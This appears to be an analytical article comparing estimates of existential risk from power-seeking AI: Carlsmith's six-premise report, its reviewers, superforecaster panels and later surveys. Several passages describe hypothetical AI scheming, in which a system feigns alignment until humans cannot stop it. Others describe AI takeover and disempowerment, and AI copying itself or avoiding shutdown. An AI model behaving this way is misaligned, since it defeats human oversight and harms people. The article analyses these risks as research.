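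Fairly modest evidence could have moved Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 10%. Those probabilities are odds of about 1 to 18.6 and 1 to 9, so the evidence, taken together, only had to be about twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Eleven months of news, papers and conversations could add up to that without anyone keeping track. Carlsmith noted that people can get more worried for good reasons they fail to notice, for instance because others around them have started to agree. But he named no model, experiment or event between April 2021 and March 2022 that moved him, so readers cannot check the evidence.

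Two possible changes of method make the rise harder to explain. At Harvard, Carlsmith worried that an author who is unwilling to be confident about any premise will get a lower total just by adding more premises, and that the number of premises is arbitrary. He said this right after announcing the higher estimate but did not say it had caused the rise. He was also "disturbed" by how much people disagreed about the risk. Some reviewers of the report put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70 or 80% and others put it very low, and he was taking this into account in a way he called hazy and not especially principled. The reviewers' views could have raised his figure or kept it lower, depending on how he weighed them.

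In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky blamed the original 5% entirely on the format, calling Carlsmith's report a blatant case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's explanation is different, and his three-premise version gives some reason to believe it. In that version, he gave a 35% chance that alignment would be difficult if APS systems were feasible, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it was. Multiplying these gives 7%, so he would have been 93% confident of safety once the systems were feasible. He was about as confident with two stages left to multiply as he had been with five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had deliberately made the two versions agree and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six premises.

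The main cause was probably a consistency correction, since Carlsmith says so and he presented the same argument before and after the change. How much other influences contributed is unknown, probably even to him. He gave his explanation more than a year after the lecture, in an essay about people who fail to anticipate their own future worry, so he had a reason to remember his revision as an example of that mistake. Still, if his explanation is right, the best-known rise in a conjunctive estimate of AI catastrophe was due more to how he arrived at 5% than to anything AI systems did.

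### His later figures

In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He was estimating something different from what he had estimated in 2022, so this figure is not an update of the earlier one.

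| Date | Carlsmith's figure | What he was estimating |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 5% | All six premises are true by 2070 |
| March 2022 | Above 10% | All six premises are true |
| May 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| March 2023 | Greater than 10% | AI permanently disempowers humanity within his lifetime |
| November 2025 | "Double-digit" | The technology destroys humanity's entire future, with no date given |

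Carlsmith's estimate from March 2023 covers nearly the same thing as his original one. He had given disempowerment a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe, so leaving out that last step barely alters the total, and he had chosen 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long. The figure from 2025 is harder to compare. It has no deadline, so it includes catastrophes after 2070, which would make it higher than the old estimate even if he had learned nothing new. He also didn't limit it to the route the six premises describe, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%.

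One would expect the total to have risen, because the outlook for premise 1 changed so much. *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI* supports Carlsmith's view of when the systems would arrive with, among other evidence, a prediction from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI in 2038. By September 2023 the site's forecast had moved to 2027. If Carlsmith had raised premise 1 from 65% to 90% and changed nothing else, a total of 10% would have become almost 14%. He could still have described that estimate as greater than 10%, or as double-digit.

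Carlsmith has also written at length about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. A probability of scheming would cover only one part of premise 3, so it would not be directly comparable to 5% or 10%.

In the 2025 post, Carlsmith said he had become more pessimistic after spending much of the previous year thinking through, in detail, what he considered the most promising plan for making superintelligent AI safe. The plan was either to get lucky and find that the problem doesn't require rapid scientific advances, or to have weaker AI systems solve it. He thought this more promising than some prominent critics did, but nowhere near good enough. He had also attributed the earlier doubling of his estimate to thinking harder about the problem, but this time he put no number on the change.

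## What the report's reviewers estimated, and what they said later

The reviewers of Carlsmith's draft differed from one another far more than his second estimate differed from his first. Open Philanthropy used a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to ask for a probability on each of the six premises, and most reviewers filled it in. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his answers to the form August 2021 and noted that they gave his views as of July. Carlsmith (2021) published ten reviews in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and later added two more. Another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make a review public in that format.

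The twelve public totals range from one in five million to more than three in four. A dash means the reviewer gave no separate figure.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
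| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith, April 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
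| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | >77% |

The last column gives each reviewer's overall probability, which may differ from the product of the stage estimates. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he states 65%, partly because he thinks splitting an argument into stages lowers the answer. Soares and Lifland share this complaint. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave only three figures: 85% that the systems become feasible, 95% that alignment is hard if they do, and 95% that deployed misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe.

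Open Philanthropy sought out these reviewers, and most were philosophers or already worked on AI risk. Their median estimate of just under 3% therefore does not measure what experts in general believed.

### Which premises divide them

Premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, most clearly separates the reviewers with totals above Carlsmith's from those with totals below his. All five in the higher group gave it at least 65%, and in the lower group only the anonymous software engineer gave it more than 50%. Premise 1 separates the groups much less clearly, although the estimates range from 10% to over 99%. The two people with the lowest totals were both more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive. Even if Thorstad learned that it had arrived, his total could rise by only a third.

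Thorstad's total is so small because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. With Carlsmith's 40% for both and his other answers unchanged, his total would have been about 0.7%, or 32,000 times as large.

The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at a total of 2%, but from very different estimates. Wallace thought the systems had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of causing enormous damage if people had good reason to build them, did so, and found them hard to align. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If such systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would stay between 2 and 3%.

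### The case for lower figures

Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, called premise 3 the most important point of disagreement. He accepted that power would help a system achieve almost any objective, but doubted that a system with a flawed objective would therefore try to seize power.

Garfinkel described a hypothetical robot that developers train to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They punish anything resembling violence in many different settings, but the training building has only one fire exit. In a new building, the robot walks through fire exits but still hurts nobody. It is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power. Garfinkel saw no reason to think that such harmless failures would be rare.

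Garfinkel also asked how training could turn a helpful assistant into an AI that tries to take over. He argued that it would have to pass through many intermediate forms of behaviour, such as clumsy attempts at manipulation, and that people would have to keep rewarding these for a long time. He noted that human evolution did reward violence, with about one killing for every four people who passed on their genes by some high-end estimates, but developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder. He thought it an open question whether making a useful AI that doesn't kill everyone is hard, like making a plane that doesn't crash, or easy, like making trousers that don't explode.

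Carlsmith liked Garfinkel's trousers example, but replied that he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives. A system trained to do science might come to want knowledge above everything else, realise that people would stop it if it acted on this desire, and behave perfectly until they could no longer stop it. Each reward would then strengthen the scheming along with the good behaviour. He said he would feel a lot better if he knew this would never happen. Garfinkel's argument is strong when developers can see the failure, but it applies much less to this case.

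Garfinkel was less sure about planning, because a system that tries out ideas in its own internal simulation could move towards dangerous behaviour without anyone noticing. He doubted that planning would emerge in the simplest kinds of neural network, and said the most relevant evidence on whether it emerges in other kinds would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Developers have since built language models that do, but they trained these models to reason at length, so the result isn't quite the spontaneous planning he had in mind.

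Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. He expected AI systems to do serious damage but thought people would then stop them, because dangerous agents already keep one another in check. His example was China, which he described as a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that a rogue AI would face rival systems, advanced cyber defences and governments that could cut off its supply of computer chips or, if necessary, destroy its data centres with missiles. To win, AI systems would have to either improve extremely fast or all deceive everybody in similar ways for years.

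Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect humans, any more than competition between humans has protected chimpanzees. He imagined a world full of powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, which might keep one another in check while humans lost any influence over what happened. The systems could also fail together without conspiring, because if nobody knew how to align them, everybody's would be misaligned for the same reason. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on humans having AI they can trust, or at least control, when problems arise.

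He put premise 6 at 50% partly because it is conditional on a takeover having happened. People would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and would probably win, so the systems that do take over are more likely to be ones nobody much minded. Such a system might, for example, maximise economic output but neglect opera. He also thought an AI might end up with better values than ours. But he had already left most of the mild takeovers out of premise 5, so he may have counted some of this optimism twice. His total was also lower because he expected the technology to arrive late. With Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1, it would have been 1.3% instead of 0.5%.

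### The case for higher figures

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called that number "much too low". One of his main reasons was that he expected little help from warning shots, on which Carlsmith had based much of his hope for premises 4 and 5. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the argument in The Alignment Newsletter (2021). Only a system within a narrow range of ability could do a trillion dollars of damage but not defeat humanity, and Soares expected development to pass straight through that range. He thought people would carry on even if a warning did come, just as COVID-19 had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

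Aschenbrenner had drawn the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. American regulators had paused a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country had run trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although such trials might have made vaccines available at least six months earlier. He concluded that society is far too cautious about new technology and would shut down a misbehaving AI. The events both men described were real, but they don't establish how governments would treat a technology that was both dangerous and extremely profitable. The disagreement does show that a warning shot might do little to bring reviewers closer together, since each already had a way to interpret the response to one.

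Kokotajlo was pessimistic about nearly every stage, but his most distinctive estimate was an even chance that APS systems would arrive by 2030. He started from how much computing power it would take to train one with the methods of 2020. He argued that someone who is 80% confident that a trillion times the 2020 level would be enough should be at least 40% confident that a million times would be. Otherwise they would be claiming to know that the threshold lies in the upper half of a range they know very little about. He expected developers to get most of the way to a million times the 2020 level within the decade.

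Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that a trillion times would be enough, a 25% chance that a million times would be, and about a 20% chance that the systems would arrive by 2030. Kokotajlo said that 20% and 50% were not very different for practical purposes, but Carlsmith thought they could be. Their estimates for 2070 were much closer, at 65% and 77%, so their disagreement about timing matters mostly through the later premises.

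Lifland, a forecaster, thought the premises made it easy to overlook how many people might build dangerous systems. He asked how the world could reach a point where nobody would ever deploy an AI that disempowers humanity, rather than whether a particular AI or group of AIs would do so. If a hundred developers each had an independent 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that they all avoided it would be 37%. This is one reason he gave 80% for premise 5, twice Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith agreed that a safe future requires reaching such a stable point. The size of the effect depends on how many developers can build these systems and on whether early successes help the others, which the arithmetic leaves out.

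### Why the two late reviews are not a trend

Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Their totals are 30% and 12%, while the median total of the ten earlier reviews is 2%. Someone comparing these numbers by date might conclude that reviewers became alarmed as language models improved.

That pattern could arise without any reviewer changing their mind, because Lifland and Levinstein were new to the list, and adding reviewers can raise a group's median. Lifland's review also appeared before ChatGPT. Levinstein's appeared after GPT-4, but the date Carlsmith added a review doesn't show when the reviewer formed the views in it.

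The estimates for individual premises are another reason to doubt that progress in AI made the late reviewers more worried. That worry should have shown most directly in premise 1, but Lifland gave it 65% and Levinstein 75%, close to the earlier ten's median of 70%. The two differed from most of the others in thinking alignment harder and large-scale damage more likely, but some people already thought so in 2021, and measuring a change of mind requires the same person to answer the same question twice.

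### Changes by the same people

Shah, who was not one of the twelve, gave two estimates. In December 2021 he wrote in The Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's, and had got a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 through this argument. He then decided that he had underestimated premise 4, which concerns a trillion dollars of damage, and said he would now get something more like 4%. He published only the totals, but if nothing else changed, his probability for premise 4 must have risen by about a third. He mentioned no new evidence, so this was a correction for consistency. He described his remaining difference from Carlsmith as tiny compared with the uncertainty they shared.

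Garfinkel later doubted his total. In a comment on the published reviews, he wrote that he was a little surprised to see his answers multiply to 0.4%, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. His overall impression was about five times his stage-by-stage answer, though no news had come out in between. Like Carlsmith, who did not expect to feel 92% safe, he had found that two of his own beliefs were inconsistent. He was open to the idea that having so many stages had lowered the product, but he didn't replace his total or say which premises he would raise.

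In his review, Lifland put 30% on catastrophe by the route the six premises describe, and 35 to 40% on any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. The second figure is higher because it also includes other routes, not because he revised the first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland later worked on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, with Kokotajlo leading the team. A podcast episode about it from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours quoted its opening claim that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. That claim is relevant to premise 1 and consistent with the date Kokotajlo had favoured in 2021. But a scenario describes one course of events, so it can't be converted into new probabilities for the six premises.

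### Thorstad's argument since 2021

Thorstad has published far more about his reasons than about his probability estimate. In 2023 he devoted three instalments of a blog series on inflated risk estimates to Carlsmith's report, as he recalls in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. His working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) develops part of the case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) is the fullest version. It repeats much of the working paper and gives no new probability.

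Thorstad disputes the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems will take it from us". Soares and Yudkowsky defend the idea behind that step in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They write that drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel at some point. Thorstad would accept this. But he says that although money would help him with many of his goals, he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe assumes that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and thinks nobody has established it.

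Soares and Yudkowsky answer that the danger comes from indifference, not malice. A driver who cared nothing for other people would have only one reason to pay, the fear of getting caught. So the two sides disagree mainly about what training puts into a system besides its main goal.

Thorstad is optimistic on that question. He says slight misalignment is easy to imagine, such as a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. The known examples of worse failures mostly involve simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, and language models understand far more than these programs. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and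 gave sensible moral reasons.

This is decent evidence that developers won't have to write human values out as a crude formula, a common worry before language models. It is much weaker evidence about how a system will act. A model can answer a question about ethics correctly and still act differently in the middle of a long task, as people can. A model that was hiding its aims, as in Carlsmith's story about the science system, would also give the correct answer.

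Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that for most possible goals it is better to keep one's options open. For example, suppose a machine can either shut itself down or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the machine does better by staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one case out of a hundred.

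Thorstad replies by supposing that the off switch instead leads to a large "Dreamland", where the machine can move forever among harmless states such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and the danger has an easy fix. One could object that a clever machine would see all the sheep as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this objection, but if it is right, counting outcomes is little help in predicting what the machine will do. He makes the same point about people, since there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. How someone came to have their values is what matters, and the theorem doesn't model training.

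This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will work. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, and that doesn't make the claim false. A reader could accept every step in the paper and still give premise 3 a probability of 10 or 20%. To justify 0.1%, Thorstad needs a further principle, and he defends one in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He argues that a strong claim that seems implausible to begin with needs extensive argument before anyone gives it more than a trivial probability. But people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Soares, for example, thinks the strong claim is that humanity will get through safely.

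The paper also addresses only part of why Thorstad's original total was so low. It discusses whether systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but barely addresses the 0.5% chance he gave them of succeeding. If he raised his estimate for premise 3 a hundredfold, to 10%, and kept his other estimates the same, his total would still be 0.002%.

Because he uses GPT-4o as evidence, the behavior of other models can also count against his view. If a model's refusal to harm people is a reason to think alignment is easier, then under the expected-evidence rule, a capable model that knowingly harms people in pursuit of a task must be a reason to think it is harder.

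## How superforecasters rated the same premises up to May 2023

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers were philosophers or already worked on AI risk. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, asked its superforecasters to rate the same six premises. They have an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, many of them about geopolitics. Open Philanthropy agreed to a $231,000 contract with the company for the review, which the FTX Future Fund had started before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

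Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment counted as AI experts, each completed a survey alone in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey was much like the one Carlsmith's other reviewers had filled in, with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these superforecasters, and others who joined them, could challenge one another and change their answers. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

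| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
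| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters rated the first three premises together as more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three as far less likely, which is why their overall estimate was lower. Their figures give a 42% chance that by 2070 people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. Carlsmith's figures give 21%. If all three premises hold, his figures give a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and theirs give 0.5%. The largest part of that gap comes from premise 5, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

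### What changed between the rounds

The median estimate for premise 1 rose from 67.5% to 80% over the months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This is what one would expect if the new models had impressed people, but the medians aren't enough to confirm this, because some May respondents hadn't answered in September and those who had were also reacting to one another's arguments.

The median for Premise 6 fell from 76.5% to 40%, although better chatbots are little evidence about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The make-up of the group could matter a lot here. In September, the median had been 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the others, with few answers in between. When opinion is split like that, the median can move a long way without anyone changing their mind. Adding six people with answers of 20% or less would have lowered the September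 median to 35%.

The AI experts on the panel thought alignment was harder than the other panelists did, with a median of 65% on premise 3 against 40%, but they thought a trillion dollars of damage was less likely, at 13.5% against 40%.

It is unclear whether the panel as a whole became more worried. The overall probability it stated roughly tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, but the product of its median estimates for each premise fell by about three quarters.

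### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

In May, the median estimates for the stages multiplied to only a fifth of the total the panel stated. This can happen even when each forecaster's total equals the product of their own stage estimates. Suppose three people judge an argument with two stages. Ann gives the stages 20% and 100%, Bob gives them 100% and 20%, and Cat gives 20% to both. Their totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median total is 20%. But the median for each stage is also 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%.

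In September, the gap ran the other way. Multiplying each forecaster's six answers and then taking the median gives about 0.14%, less than a sixth of the product of the medians. A single very low answer makes a forecaster's product tiny, and different forecasters gave their very low answers at different stages. For example, one superforecaster gave premise 4 a probability of 0.001%, and another gave both premise 5 and premise 6 a probability of 0.1%.

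Some forecasters gave inconsistent answers. One AI expert's answers multiply to 0.007%, but that expert put the total at 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with a stated total of 15%. A superforecaster whose answers imply a total of about 0.0002% entered "20% or around 0%". These people may have decided that the stages had misled them, or they may have included catastrophes that bypass some of the premises, although the question was about all six being true. Links between the premises can't explain the mismatch, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold. We can't tell from the May medians alone how much of the fivefold gap comes from such inconsistency and how much from the use of medians.

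### More confident in APS systems than in AGI

Good Judgment also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a human, would exist. In May 2023 the median forecasts were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Yet the panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two 2070 figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he left open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

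An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, so it can be less general than AGI. Premise 1 also holds if people could build such systems at a feasible cost, even if nobody has. Both differences make AGI less likely than feasible APS systems. Both questions have a 2070 deadline, so the deadline can't explain the gap. Taken at face value, the figures mean that AGI still doesn't exist in 2070 in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible.

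Some forecasters may believe that. Others may have had weaker systems in mind than Carlsmith did when they answered premise 1, which would also help explain why they thought such systems were unlikely to disempower anyone. One of the AI experts found "strategic awareness" so ambiguous that they gave two complete sets of forecasts, one for each reading.

The panel also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about 2.4%, which is more than the panel's 1% for all six premises. The two estimates are compatible because the AGI question covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that happen in ways other than the one Carlsmith describes.

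### Why superforecasters expected people to stay in control

The Forecasting Research Institute studied superforecasters' reasons in a separate project in April and May 2023. It brought together eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about it. The institute recruited its own participants and asked its own questions, so their reasons are only a guide to the reasoning behind the Good Judgment figures.

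Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought AI would take much longer to go far beyond human abilities in every field, and that few systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. They also expected society to respond better to the dangers, and thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Some argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intellectual ones, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

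Confidence that society would respond effectively is a direct reason to assign low probabilities to premises 4 and 5, and Carlsmith's doubts about them rested largely on it too. The difficulty of killing everyone is a weaker reason, because humans could permanently lose control and still survive.

The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future. The concerned group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

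Eight weeks of reading and discussion barely brought the sceptics and the concerned group closer. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups were much closer on a broader question, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to either extinction or a severe fall in population or wellbeing within the next thousand years.

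The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. One of the most informative questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that the answer to even one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points on average.

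### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters but not heavily, and he gave no new number. Good Judgment had published 17 of the 21 September reviews, and the arguments he had read there hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, which he saw as largely an ethical question. Replacing the panel's 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of the panel's medians to 0.5%, still only a tenth of his 2021 total.

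He accepted that the expected-evidence rule required him to lower his estimate somewhat, to the extent that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it. The revision could reasonably be small if the lower numbers didn't greatly surprise him. He hadn't written down a prediction, but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely. Suppose he had been 80% sure of them, and would have raised his own estimate by four percentage points if the superforecasters' numbers had been higher. He then had to lower it by one point when their numbers were lower, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

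Carlsmith's revision was partly a change of method, since he was also giving more weight to outside opinion in general. He said another reason he had become more sceptical of his own reasoning was that financial markets and academic economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

His point about the written reviews is less reassuring than it sounds. As he acknowledged, people often disagree less about which considerations matter than about how much weight each deserves, and successful forecasters may be best at judging those weights. If so, a reader could find their arguments unimpressive and still have good reason to trust their estimates.

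Carlsmith compared himself to experts in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. One participant replied that there had been barely any arguing, at least in their group, and that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. Another recalled how tedious it was to reword the same general scepticism for dozens of slightly different questions. The study of sceptics and concerned experts is better evidence that the disagreement persists after real discussion, but it had only 22 participants.

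### The 2022 tournament and the superforecasters' record

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. It asked 169 people about the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 9% and 20%.

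A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of one caused by AI by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, while the experts gave 5% and 12%. Participants estimated these probabilities directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. They were also forecasting deaths on that scale, not a permanent takeover, and an AI could cause either without the other. The 2.13% therefore can't show that Good Judgment's panel was wrong to say 1%.

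Some of the disagreement may come from how people joined each group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said of using the two sets of forecasts as a basis for debate, "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here."

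In a survey after the tournament, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Good Judgment's panel gave it 40%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may not explain the difference, because the two groups of forecasters weren't the same and the tournament used a demanding definition of AGI, under which cheap AI has to be able to replace human labour completely or transform the world just as profoundly.

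By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, critics say that superforecasters have consistently and badly underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks. One defender of superforecasters agreed that this counts against them but said that forecasting the effects of AI also takes judgement about regulation and how quickly technology spreads, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. A former Metaculus employee reported that many of the superforecasters they had questioned knew almost none of the arguments about AI risk and weren't interested in them.

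Underestimating technical progress would have only a small effect on the panel's total. Its members already gave premise 1 a probability of 80%, and raising that to 100% would increase their stated total only from 1% to 1.25%. A poor record on AI matters more because it gives reason to doubt their general judgement about the subject, including their 25% for premise 4 and 5% for premise 5. No question resolved so far directly tests those two estimates.

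### Superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It compares answers from the same people, which avoids the problem with Good Judgment's two rounds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, found that superforecasters had come to expect more of AI since 2025. In the first survey, the largest group, 38%, thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the decade". By 2026, the largest group, 43%, expected it to be the technology of the century. Most individual changes were small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

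In the next survey, from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Good Judgment's medians from 2023 imply only about a 10% chance that misaligned power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The two estimates are compatible because the 2026 question had a much lower threshold and covered every kind of AI-driven harm. Participants most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

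For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the institute asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. These are the median experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe:

| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
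|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Like the tournament's figures, these are direct estimates, not calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. An expert's overall estimate should be an average over the possible speeds of progress, weighted by their likelihood, so for 2100 it would probably be between 2% and 10%. The tournament's experts gave 12% in 2022, but they were a different group, so the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried.

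In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A low estimate for premise 5 depends on governments being willing to impose such restrictions, and this forecast, unlike the 5% estimate, can be checked within a few years.

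## Liam Robins's estimates of 2025 and 2026

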